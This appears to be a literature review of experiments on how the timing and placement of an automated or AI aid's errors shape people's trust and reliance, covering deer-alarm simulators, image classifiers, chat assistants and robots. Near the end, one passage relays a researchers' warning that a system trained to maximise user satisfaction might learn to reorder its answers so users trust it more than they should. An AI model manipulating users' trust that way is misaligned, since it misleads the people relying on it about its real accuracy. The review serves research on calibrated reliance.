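# Trial order, error placement and carryover in experiments on reliance on automated and AI advice

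## How reliance experiments script an aid's errors

Reliance experiments measure how far people act on advice from a machine. The machine, or aid, may be a collision alarm, a diagnostic program or a chat assistant, and it may be real or simulated. Participants make a series of decisions with the aid's advice, some of which is wrong, and the researchers record when they follow it. Early work dealt mostly with alarms and automatic controllers in vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants. Much of the recent work uses AI models that classify, diagnose or answer questions. Its procedure comes from research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides.

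In many of these experiments, the researchers choose beforehand which pieces of advice will be wrong, deciding both how many errors to include and where in the session to put them. Most of the attention has gone to the number of errors, but the subject here is their positions.

### One trial and one session

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used a common trial design. Participants read a science question with two possible answers, such as whether three or four basic units of a DNA molecule encode a single amino acid, and picked one. The aid then gave its recommendation with a confidence figure, such as 85%, and participants kept or changed their answer. After the screen showed the correct answer (outcome feedback), they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10. Each session had 30 trials. The simulated aid was right on 71% of trials in one version and 64% in another.

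Participants answer once before seeing the advice so that researchers can tell whether it changed their minds or merely matched what they already thought. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used this sequence of answer, advice and revision.

Monitoring tasks work differently. Sanchez's (2006) doctoral dissertation, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, describes experiments in which participants operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour while an automated system warned them of deer ahead. The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each, with each event equivalent to a trial. Participants did not give a first answer, but they could press the space bar to look outside and check for themselves. Sanchez counted each check as a failure to rely on the aid. Checking interrupted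 participants' other task, keeping a drifting square centred on the screen, because they could not do both at once.

Experiments differ in the outcome feedback they give, which largely determines whether participants notice that advice was wrong. Participants who never discover an error can hardly respond to where it falls in the session. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chat assistant. Over the first four questions, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so constant error did not make the assistant less persuasive.

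### Measuring reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's advice, while trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Reliance tends to rise with trust. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors accepted 26% of the aid's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But in Sanchez's experiment, older adults gave the aid higher trust ratings than younger adults did and relied less on its alarms. Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence about reliance, and vice versa.

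The timing of the rating also matters. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a rating after every trial, so they could trace how it changed over the session. Sanchez asked only once, at the end, soon after the last trials.

When participants choose between fixed answers, the usual measure of reliance is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the advice. Suppose a participant completes 20 trials and their first answer matches the advice on 12 of them. On the other eight, they change to the advice six times, so the switch rate is 6/8, or 75%. The 12 trials of agreement are excluded because following advice one already agreed with is little evidence of reliance.

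Overreliance means following the aid when its advice is wrong. If the advice was wrong on three of those eight trials and the participant switched to it on two of them, overreliance is 2/3. (Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.) Some researchers instead count every wrong recommendation that matches the final answer, whatever the participant thought at first. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) counted this way in *AI Knows Best?*, in which people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. This method also counts mistakes that people would have made without the aid. On the cases where the aid was wrong, participants who saw no advice still scored 52% to 54% for "over-reliance". With the aid's label on screen, the figures were 66% for experienced tutors and 76% for others, and only the difference can be attributed to the aid. Where first answers are available, *Beyond AI advice*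 (2026) avoids the problem by counting only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagreed, with separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice.

Numerical estimates need another measure, because people can move partway toward the advice. Weight of advice is the distance that the estimate moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, a participant guesses that a flight distance is 400 km, receives the advice 500 km and settles on 450 km. The estimate has moved 50 of a possible 100 km, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that the participant adopted it fully. Participants occasionally overshoot the advice, and researchers commonly cut those values back to 1. People usually move less than halfway. *A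 meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% toward advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

### Why researchers script the errors

Scripting an aid's errors gives researchers much more control than waiting for a real aid to fail. A capable model may fail on only a few cases, and those are likely to be unusual, which makes it hard to separate participants' reactions to the error from their reactions to the case. With scripted advice, researchers can give every participant the same number of errors, or give one group right advice and another group wrong advice on the same case.

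The simplest way to script an aid's errors is to write its advice by hand instead of using a model. Human-computer interaction researchers call this the "Wizard of Oz" method. According to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, the method gives researchers full control over the behaviour they want to study, including the aid's accuracy and types of error, but realistic behaviour is hard to imitate. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated aids.

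Generative AI allows a compromise in which a real model produces the output and the researchers plant the errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a chat assistant's responses and checked how much of it reached the participants' finished work. Jones and colleagues instructed a language model to argue for the answer they assigned it, whether true or false.

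Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, randomly assigned 577 participants to watch an AI tool fail on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Because the experiment set the number of errors and assigned participants at random, the lower bids can be attributed to the additional errors.

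### Error rate and error placement

The experiment with the diagrams varied the error rate, the share of trials on which the aid is wrong. Automation researchers more often use the term reliability, the number of correct operations divided by the total, which equals one minus the error rate. Two sequences of trials with the same error rate, and so the same reliability, can still differ in error placement, the positions at which the errors fall.

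Sanchez illustrated the difference with two hypothetical aids that were both 70% reliable after ten events but made their errors at different points. For example, an early-error aid might be wrong on trials 2, 3 and 4, and a late-error aid on trials 8, 9 and 10. The table shows the percentage of advice that was correct up to and including each trial.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
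|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-error aid | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 57 | 63 | 67 | 70 |
| Late-error aid | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 78 | 70 |

The two rows match only at their ends. After trial 4, one participant's aid has been wrong three times out of four, while the other's has made no errors. Someone who kept an exact tally and gave every trial equal weight would still judge the two aids alike at the end. Sanchez thought that people probably do not weigh events so evenly, and that the weight of an error probably depends on what came before it.

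Error placement also affects how overreliance is measured. Overreliance can appear only on trials where the advice is wrong. With the early-error aid, those trials come when participants hardly know the aid, and with the late-error aid, they come after seven correct recommendations in a row. A raw comparison of overreliance between the two would therefore compare newcomers with people who have had good reason to be less vigilant. One remedy is to measure reliance only after the scripted history ends. Jones and colleagues added a fifth conversation after the four scripted ones, and Anthis and colleagues took participants' bids only after all ten demonstrations.

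### Choices about placement

The simplest choice is whether errors come early or late. Sanchez tested this by placing the same 11 errors in the first half of the hour, in the second half or throughout, and found lower trust when the errors were recent. Errors can also be clustered or spaced out. Both aids in the table have clustered errors; an aid that failed on trials 2, 6 and 10 would have the same error rate without a cluster. Researchers also choose how long a run of correct advice precedes the first error, since a long run gives people time to form high expectations. When participants work under several conditions in turn, such as different displays or aids, researchers must also decide which condition comes first.

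Researchers often make these choices in passing while studying other questions. Chen and colleagues, who were interested in explanations, fixed the aid's accuracy at 80% over the 20 tasks in each condition and made the first five suggestions always correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it. The four errors therefore fell among the remaining 15 tasks, an error rate of about 27%, and no participant saw an error until after at least five correct suggestions. This precaution was sensible for their purpose, but it means they measured overreliance only after a run of correct suggestions had reassured participants.

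Other experiments leave the placement of errors to chance. Srinivasan and Thomason randomly generated ten sequences of 30 trials and assigned each participant to one. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a comparison of augmented-reality displays, had eight trials per condition, with five optimal suggestions, two mediocre ones and one that was the worst available. It randomised the order and balanced it across participants. This keeps placement from favouring one display, but it cannot show whether placement affected the results.

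For a long time, readers could seldom find out how an aid's errors had been distributed over a session. Sanchez listed eight studies of automation reliability published between 1993 and 2004, including one of Sanchez's own, and observed that none mentioned this distribution. Some of this neglect persists. Twenty years later, Raees and Papangelis still describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored.

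### Four terms for effects of order

A primacy effect occurs when earlier experience with the aid influences a person's judgement more than later experience does, and a recency effect is the reverse. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, explain how researchers tell the two apart in studies of causal learning. Participants see a cause that promotes an effect in the first half of a session and prevents it in the second, so that the relation averages zero over the session. If they judge at the end that the cause promotes the effect, the first half has influenced them more. Such experiments have found both primacy and recency, though usually only slight ones. If an aid makes a fixed number of errors, early errors would harm the final judgement of it more under primacy, and late errors would do so under recency.

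The other two terms, carryover and counterbalancing, are also used in medical trials in which each patient receives several treatments in turn. Carryover is the influence of an earlier trial or condition on behaviour in a later one. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025), a guideline for such trials, defines it as the effect of one period's treatment persisting into the next. Studies of error placement aim to measure carryover within a session, from an error to the trials after it. Carryover between conditions is usually unwanted, because distrust of one aid may carry over to the next. Researchers try to limit it by counterbalancing, which means varying the order of conditions across participants.

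A period effect is a change over the session that would occur under any condition, such as from practice or fatigue. It complicates every comparison of early errors with late ones. By the second half of Sanchez's hour-long session, participants had spent thirty minutes learning to steer and check for deer, and they may also have been tired, whether or not the aid had made a mistake yet.

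## The case that early errors do the most lasting damage

Some argue that early errors do the most damage because new users have almost nothing else to judge an aid by. An error on trial 2 is half of a user's experience with the aid, while an error on trial 30 comes after 29 other recommendations, perhaps all of them good. Proponents of this view also argue that the damage lasts, because a poor opinion of the aid changes how users interpret its later advice and how much of it they look at.

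### Why an early error might have lasting effects

The imbalance alone explains a large drop in trust but not a lasting one. Suppose a user starts as if the aid had already been right four times and wrong once, so they expect it to be right 80% of the time, and then adds each result to that tally. An error on trial 1 lowers the estimate to 4/6, or 67%, a drop of 13 points. If the aid instead gives 20 correct recommendations and errs on trial 21, the estimate falls from 24/25 (96%) to 24/26 (92%), a drop of 4 points.

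The estimate recovers faster after the early error. Four correct recommendations bring it back to 80%, whereas it takes 24 to return to 96% after the late error. If both users see 20 correct recommendations and one error in all, both finish at 92%. So for someone who weighs every trial equally, an early error lowers the estimate more than a late one does, but for fewer trials.

Early errors can do lasting harm only if users give less than full weight to the good advice that follows. A user who has decided that the aid is poor may attribute its later successes to luck or easy cases, and treat any further error as confirmation. Psychologists use the term anchoring for judgements that stay too close to their starting point.

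An early error may also do lasting damage because the user stops consulting the aid and doesn't see its later successes. Suppose the user in the example consults the aid only while expecting it to be right at least 70% of the time. After an error on trial 1 the estimate is 67%, so the user stops consulting the aid, misses the 20 correct recommendations and still believes 67% at the end of the session. The user whose aid erred on trial 21 has an estimate of 92% and keeps consulting it, although neither user has reasoned badly from what they saw.

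This second process can occur only when people who decline the aid's help do not find out how good it would have been. Many experiments do not meet this condition. In the usual sequence of answer, advice and revision, participants see every recommendation whether they want it or not, and with outcome feedback they also learn whether it was right. The effects of early errors could therefore last longer in ordinary use, where people can close the program, than in the laboratory.

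### Large errors and control over predictions

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*. They ran two experiments in which a predictive algorithm made a substantial error either when people first started using it or after they had used it for an extended period. An early error caused a substantial and lasting drop in reliance, while a late error caused a smaller, temporary one.

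The persistence of the drop matters more here than its size, because a user keeping an exact tally would also react more strongly to an early error than to a late one, but would recover from it sooner. Kim and colleagues' participants recovered more slowly from the early error than from the late one, so they were probably not just averaging what they had seen. Either anchoring or a tendency to stop paying attention to the algorithm would produce this pattern.

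When users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, however, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference. One plausible reason is that people who can adjust forecasts can respond to a small doubt by discounting the forecasts a little, then discount them less as they see them improve, whereas people who must either adopt a forecast whole or ignore it can act on doubt only by ignoring it. If so, an early error does lasting harm mainly when people have so few options that a modest loss of confidence leads them to abandon the aid.

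Alternatively, people who shape the final answer themselves may hold the algorithm less responsible for a bad one. The finding is consistent with both explanations, and a non-significant difference could still hide a small one. Either way, the result may not apply to every kind of aid, because participants who can revise their first answer as they please already have a good deal of control. Designers can seldom rule out early errors, so they might do more good by letting users adjust the output.

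### First impressions of a classifier

Before this, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) at the University of Florida had asked, in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, whether the effect of first impressions of an AI system depends on knowing the subject. Psychologists had already shown that early observations affect later behaviour towards other people, and work by Desai and colleagues on failing robots had suggested the same for machines.

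The participants reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated image classifier and a highlight over the parts of the picture that supposedly led to the label. The classifier was right on 19 images and wrong on 21. One group saw all the correct labels first, and the other saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The rest, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about the subject. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images.

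Trial order affected trust among people with entomology training but made no significant difference among novices, who trusted the classifier too much in both orders. This was probably because novices could not tell which labels were wrong. Nourani and colleagues thought that novices might respond as the experts did if they could judge the errors. Expertise may have mattered here only because it let people recognize errors, as outcome feedback does in other experiments.

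Among the trained participants, average trust over the eight ratings was significantly higher when the correct labels came first. This is weaker evidence for a first-impression effect than it looks, because the ratings were spread over the session. A participant who reported only the percentage of labels that had been correct so far would average about 80% with correct labels first and about 17% with wrong labels first. The averages would therefore differ widely even if first impressions had no special influence.

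The change in trust is more informative. Between the first rating and the last, the running percentage of correct labels falls from 100% to 47.5% in one order and rises from 0% to 47.5% in the other, so an even-handed observer's trust should move by similar amounts in opposite directions. The trained participants' trust fell sharply when the classifier got worse but rose only slightly when it got better. Their comments fit this pattern. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, eight described some increase in trust, 11 said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust had declined, although the classifier made all its errors in the first 21 images. One noticed that accuracy had improved greatly towards the end but had already dismissed the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

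Participants estimated the classifier's accuracy after all 40 images. These estimates are even better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same labels. Trained participants who had seen the correct labels first gave significantly higher estimates than those who had seen them last, which is a primacy effect in the strict sense. But a trust questionnaire given at the same point showed no significant effect of order (p = 0.055), and the experiment did not measure reliance. The classifier was also wrong more than half the time, so the experts who dismissed it early were roughly right.

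### First impressions and task performance

The group did study reliance in its next experiment. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave participants a search tool for cooking videos, built on a real model that recognised actions, objects and locations. Participants used it to work out whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. They built queries from drop-down menus, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. They could accept the sorting or check it by watching the videos. The researchers had written each rule to bring out either a strength or a weakness of the model, and they varied which kind came first. They also showed some participants explanations of the model's answers.

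People who saw the model's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more mistakes about the rules than people who saw its weaknesses first, but they judged its abilities more accurately. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves. They underestimated the model, perhaps because they used it less and so saw less of what it did well.

Calling the effect of early errors "damage" therefore assumes that people should rely on the aid. In this task, people could check the videos themselves, and early errors lowered their opinion of the model but also made them more careful. Participants who saw the model's strengths first reached its weak points late, after good results had given them less reason to check. Their additional mistakes may not reflect a lasting first impression.

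The experiment also controlled error placement less tightly than a scripted sequence would, because what participants saw depended on their queries. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, raised this objection and noted that participants could not correct the model's outputs. They found only small order effects in a task where people could correct them. By then the Florida group had presented the kitchen experiment again in a journal article, *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), which also discussed the role of users' backgrounds.

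### Showing people an aid's weaknesses first

If first impressions are so influential, the order of examples in a training session should matter too. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants judged ten reviews with an aid's advice, went through eight more in a middle phase and then judged another ten. The aid was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

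In the middle phase, three of the four groups "debugged" the aid on eight reviews. For each review, they said whether its advice was correct, adjusted the words it had highlighted as evidence and then received feedback. The advice was wrong on four of the eight. One group saw the wrong advice first, one saw the correct advice first, and one saw the reviews in random order. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary trials without feedback.

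The order made no significant difference to reliance in the final batch or to the change in reliance from the first. Even so, He and colleagues drew attention to the group that saw the wrong advice first, whose switch rate dropped from 39% to 29%. In the three debugging groups together, it dropped from 34% to 28%. The wrong-first group's drop was larger because it started higher, which could easily be chance, and it ended up at almost the same rate as the debugging groups as a whole. The same is true when the participant's first answer was wrong and the aid was right. In those cases, the wrong-first group's switch rate went from 43% to 29%, and the combined rate from 38% to 30%.

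The number of high scorers supports the first-impression argument slightly more. In the final batch, 14 of the 60 people who had seen the correct advice first did about as well as the aid or better, not counting anyone who always followed it. So did nine of 58 in the wrong-first group and nine of 59 in the random-order group. The researchers took this as partial support for an effect of order, but the difference is five people, and the group that had done no debugging had 11 high scorers out of 57.

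The experiment was not an ideal test of first impressions, because participants had already worked through ten reviews with the aid before the debugging began, although the debugging gave them their first feedback on its advice. They also had no high opinion of the aid to lose, guessing on average that about six of its ten recommendations in a batch were right when eight were. Unlike in the kitchen experiment, relying less on the aid was likely to reduce their accuracy, since they averaged 64% even with its help and the aid alone scored 80%.

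### Recovery after early errors

*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) more directly challenges the claim that the damage lasts. In the study, 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice, with an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

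These results support half of the view that early errors do the most lasting damage. Early errors seem to have reduced reliance more than later ones, as Kim and colleagues had found, though a significant drop in one condition and a non-significant drop in the other do not prove that the two drops differed. Kahr and colleagues suggested that people build trust while an aid performs well and then tolerate an occasional mistake. The two studies differ on whether the damage lasted. The procedure may be one reason, since participants who received advice whether or not they trusted it could not avoid seeing the aid do well again. Someone who kept an exact tally of the aid's record would also be expected to recover quickly from an early error.

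Mesters (2025), in *When the AI is wrong*, predicted that early errors would lower both perceived trustworthiness and reliance more than late ones, but the experiment did not confirm this. Participants in a simulated chemical plant estimated the percentage of orange pixels in an image, which stood for the amount of a reactive substance in a container. They then saw an AI assistant's estimate and gave a final one. The assistant was wrong on 10% of trials, and Mesters randomly assigned participants to see these errors either early or late. The analysis covered 197 people.

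Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the groups. Mesters suspected that many participants had not noticed the errors, which is plausible when the task is to judge a percentage by eye. Participants could also move as far towards the advice as they liked, and that freedom may have removed the effect of timing in Kim and colleagues' study. Neither explanation accounts for the trust ratings. Contrary to the prediction, participants who encountered the errors late rated the assistant as significantly less trustworthy than those who encountered them early.

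## The case that late errors do the most damage

Mesters unexpectedly found low trust after late errors, but a rival view predicts this result. On this view, people judge an aid mainly by its recent performance. They remember the latest error best, and no correct advice follows it to restore their trust.

### Memory and repair

People commonly remember the last items in a series best, then the first ones, and the middle ones worst, a pattern psychologists call the serial-position effect. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) apply this to machines in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*. They argue that a robot's failure will lower a person's opinion of it disproportionately if it is the last thing the person saw the robot do.

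Good performance after an error can repair trust even when the user remembers the error perfectly. A user who saw the aid fail half an hour ago has since watched it do well, and may conclude that the error was a fluke or that the aid has improved. A user whose aid has just failed doesn't have that evidence yet.

A simple rule shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that after each trial a user moves their estimate of the aid's accuracy a tenth of the way toward 100% if the advice was right, or a tenth of the way toward 0% if it was wrong. An error on the last trial leaves the final estimate 10 points lower than correct advice would have. If *k* more trials follow the error, the gap shrinks to 10 × 0.9^*k* points. An error on the first of 20 trials (*k* = 19) leaves a gap of only about 1.4 points. If the user instead kept an exact tally of right and wrong advice, the error would lower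 the final estimate by the same amount in both cases.

Giving recent results more weight makes sense if the aid's quality changes, because old results are then a poor guide to its current quality. But this rule also makes the damage from a late error temporary. Another 19 correct recommendations would shrink the 10-point loss to 1.4 points. The argument that late errors do the most damage is therefore strongest when it is about people's opinion of the aid at the end of a session, while the argument that early errors do is about how long the harm lasts.

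### Trust after an hour with a deer alarm

Sanchez's experiment with the simulated farm vehicle, also published as a journal article in 2014, is the fullest test of this view with an automated aid. It included 60 students aged 18 to 24 and 60 people aged 65 to 75. Half of each age group used an aid that made ten false alarms and then missed one deer, while the other half used one that missed ten deer and then gave one false alarm. Sanchez tested each aid with three placements of the errors, with ten people from each age group in every combination.

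In the first-half condition, the aid made its last error at minute 28 and worked perfectly for the rest of the hour. In the second-half condition, it worked perfectly for the first 30 minutes and made its last error at minute 58. In the throughout condition, it made errors across the whole hour, with the last also at minute 58. Anyone misled by an error, whether a missed deer or a false alarm, saw a collision message and lost an acre from their score.

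After the hour, participants rated their trust in the aid from 1 to 7 and estimated its reliability as a percentage. Trust was significantly lower in the second-half condition than in either of the others. The effect was large, with placement accounting for about 30% of the variation in trust that the experiment's other factors left unexplained. Placement accounted for about 15% of the corresponding variation in estimated reliability, which was also lowest in the second-half condition.

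Older adults gave significantly lower reliability estimates when the errors came in the second half, but younger adults gave similar estimates in all three conditions. Younger adults' trust still varied with the placement of errors, so they could apparently trust an aid less without thinking it had been wrong more often.

The final error alone cannot explain these results, because it came at the same minute in the throughout and second-half conditions, yet trust was higher in the throughout condition. Participants' trust may have depended on more of their recent experience than the final error, which could explain the difference, since the second-half group saw all its errors in the last 30 minutes and the throughout group saw only about half of its errors then. If so, the first-half group should have trusted the aid most, having just seen it work perfectly for half an hour, but Sanchez reported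 no significant difference between the first-half and throughout groups.

Sanchez also suggested that the errors may have disappointed the second-half group more, because only that group had 30 perfect minutes beforehand in which to form high expectations. This explanation fits the pattern of trust at least as well as recency does. With 40 people in each condition, though, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the first-half group. It shows that a perfect half-hour followed by a run of errors leaves people with low trust, but not whether the recent errors or the earlier perfection matters more.

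### Whether checking followed trust

Participants in the second-half condition trusted the aid least at the end, but those in the throughout condition relied on it least over the whole hour. They checked for deer most often, significantly more than participants in the first-half condition.

This mismatch arises partly because the rating was given after the hour, while the total covers all 240 events. During the first 120, the second-half group had a perfect aid and gradually stopped checking. A fairer comparison would use only the last few minutes, but Sanchez did not test the three placements against each other in that way.

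The plots of checking over time suggest that behaviour responded to recent errors. Among younger adults in the second-half condition, checking fell during the perfect half-hour. People whose aid then began to miss deer looked outside more and more often while it was silent. In the first-half condition, people whose aid had missed deer gradually checked less during the silent periods of the second half-hour.

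People whose aid had given false alarms were slower to rely on it again. In the first-half condition, younger adults kept checking most of its alarms throughout the 30 error-free minutes that followed, with little sign of a return to reliance. Older adults showed no clear return either, although they rated the aid highly reliable. Correct advice seems to have restored their opinion of the aid more than their reliance on it. Because an alarm is an obvious prompt to look outside, people may have kept checking out of habit after their doubts about the aid had faded.

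The effect of error placement on checking also depended on the type of error, and this interaction was stronger than the effect of placement alone. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that late errors reduce reliance in general.

Sanchez's other experiment, with 20 young men who had driven farm vehicles, cannot show whether timing matters because the aid's errors were always spread throughout the trials. The farmers checked the aid's alarms significantly more often than the students did, although the two groups gave similar trust ratings. Sanchez suggested that farm machinery seldom goes wrong unless it is broken, so farmers may take any error to mean a permanent fault. Later correct advice would do little to reassure someone who thinks that way. Alternatively, the farmers may have checked more because they knew how serious a collision would be at harvest time.

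### The first error and the last one

Sanchez also compared how many people checked in the 15-second events just before and just after each error. Most errors produced no clear jump in checking. The exception was the first error in the second-half condition, which came after 30 perfect minutes and was followed by what Sanchez saw as a notable shift away from reliance. That would be a first-failure effect, though the evidence is thin. Among the younger adults, three more people out of ten checked alarms after the first false alarm, and five more out of ten did so after the first missed deer.

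The first-half condition also had three more people checking alarms after the first false alarm, so only the group of ten whose aid missed deer stands out. Sanchez attributed the weaker response elsewhere to low initial expectations. In the other two conditions, the first error came about two minutes into the session, when most people were still checking and had little room to check more. The first error in the session also wasn't strictly anyone's first, because a training session had already shown every participant one false alarm and one missed deer.

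The last error was always of the opposite type to the ten before it. Across both experiments, only 17 of the 140 participants (12%) caught it, whereas participants caught 54% of the other errors. By then, people with the false-alarm aid had learned to check its alarms and relax when it was silent, so a missed deer surprised them. People with the other aid had learned to check when it was silent and trust its alarms, so a false alarm surprised them.

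Late errors may therefore be dangerous even if they do not reduce trust much, because people have had time to settle into a pattern of checking that does not catch them. But Sanchez's design cannot show how much the error's position mattered. In every condition, the final error was the only one of its type and followed ten of the other type. Participants might have missed it because it was unfamiliar, because it came late, or both. To separate these explanations, a study would need some groups whose last error was of the usual type and others that saw the unusual error early. Sanchez included the unusual error to learn how people adapt to an aid's typical mistakes, so it had to come last.

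### One false alarm among 14 images

An experiment with a single error avoids most of these complications. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people review 14 images that a simulated AI classifier had labelled. Some participants imagined themselves as military operators looking for security risks, and others as social media moderators protecting teenagers. After each image they said whether they agreed with the label and then saw the correct answer.

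The classifier made at most one mistake, a false alarm in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, the last image, a random one in between, or not at all. It was either severe or mild, as rated beforehand by 117 other people. At the end, participants rated the classifier from 1 to 5 on 12 statements about trust.

Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Splitting the results by severity shows where that small difference came from.

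| Severity | Error first | Error last | Error at random | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

The timing of a mild error made almost no difference. Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, 0.26 points lower than after a severe error on the first. By a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings, with about 45 people in each group, that difference falls just short of statistical significance on its own.

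The right-hand column shows roughly how much averages vary by chance. The researchers also assigned people in the no-error condition to "severe" or "mild", but none of them saw an error, so the label should have made no difference. The two groups' averages still differed by 0.14 points, more than the overall difference between first and last errors.

The full analysis counted "never" as one of the error timings. In that analysis, timing significantly affected trust (p < 0.001), and its effect depended on how severe the error was (p = 0.005 for the interaction). A large part of these results reflects the difference between seeing a severe error and seeing none, rather than when the error occurred. When Freel and colleagues left out the no-error groups, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047) and the interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

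The comparisons between individual groups also support the late-error view less than they first appear to. All the significant ones involve people who saw a severe error last in the military scenario. Their trust was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than that of five other military groups, but those groups had seen either a mild error or no error. Comparing a severe last error with a severe first error in the same scenario would isolate timing, but that comparison is not among the significant results. However, the study's strict correction for the number of comparisons could have hidden a real difference.

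None of the comparisons in the social media scenario was significant, and Freel and colleagues concluded that late, severe errors do more harm when the stakes are high. That is plausible, but a direct test showed no sign that the combined effect of severity and timing differed between the two scenarios (p = 0.58). In the social media scenario, too, trust was 0.55 points lower after a severe last error than after no error, though this difference was not significant after correction.

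The participants' written comments are better evidence for repair. One person in the social media scenario, whose classifier had failed on the first image, wrote that it went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Others who saw a severe error first in the military scenario stayed wary. One of them thought the 13 correct answers that followed meant nothing, because the classifier was capable of substantial mistakes.

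Freel and colleagues also warned that if people forgive early errors and judge by the ending, a system could manipulate them into trusting it more than they should by putting its best answers last. A system trained to maximise user satisfaction might learn to do this without anyone intending it. They did not test such a system, and the small effects in their data suggest that reordering 14 answers would achieve little unless one of the errors was severe. They recommended keeping chronological logs that do not hide past errors.

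The experiment measured trust, not reliance. Although participants said whether they agreed with each label, an error on the final image left no later trials in which their behaviour could change.

### Robots that fail at the end

Much of the other evidence for recency comes from studies of robots. According to Freel and colleagues, Luebbers and colleagues found that people trusted a robot less, and thought it less competent, when it failed at the end of a task than when it failed earlier. The serial-position effect could explain this, but so could the lack of time to repair trust after a late failure.

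*Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which participants' pay depended on how well a robot performed. Errors at the end of a session lowered participants' final trust ratings more than errors at the beginning. When Desai's group instead tracked trust continuously, poor reliability early in the session did more harm to trust overall. Whether early or late errors appear more damaging may therefore depend on when researchers measure trust.

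Lucas and colleagues measured how far a conversational robot could influence people's answers in two ranking tasks. The robot could regain its influence after early conversational errors, particularly if it made small talk later. Late errors did more damage, especially when the participant had already got on well with the robot. This is some of the better evidence for the late-error view, because influence on people's answers is closer to reliance than their ratings are. It also fits Sanchez's suggestion that errors are more harmful when they disappoint people.

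Other robot studies suggest instead that early errors do more damage. Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors reduced trust most when they came early, although their participants read illustrated stories about a robot rather than interacting with one. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) likewise found that a robot's early performance affected trust more than its later performance did.

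Morales and colleagues ran their own test with a real robot, a large industrial model that packed 11 grocery items for each of 64 participants. It failed on the sixth, ninth and eleventh items. For half the participants the failures grew worse, starting with the robot failing to pick up a box of cereal and ending with it throwing a foam potato past the person's shoulder or swinging its arm wildly near them. The other half saw the dangerous failure first and the harmless one last.

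The order of the failures had no significant effect on ratings of the robot's trustworthiness or performance, or on confidence in it, even though 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away from the robot during the dangerous failure, a flying potato. If the latest failure dominates people's judgement, participants who saw that failure last should have trusted the robot less. The only difference was that people who saw the failures get worse said they had expected the robot to fail more than the others did. The researchers described their statistics as exploratory, and with only four people in each combination of conditions, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Every participant also saw a failure on the final item, so the experiment tested whether the worst failure does more harm when it comes last, not whether a robot that fails at the end loses more trust than one that recovers.

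## The case that placement matters little

Like Morales and colleagues' robot study, several experiments with AI aids have found that order made little or no difference. These results support a third view, that people who can judge each piece of advice for themselves respond to its quality and have little use for the aid's history, so it matters little where the errors occur.

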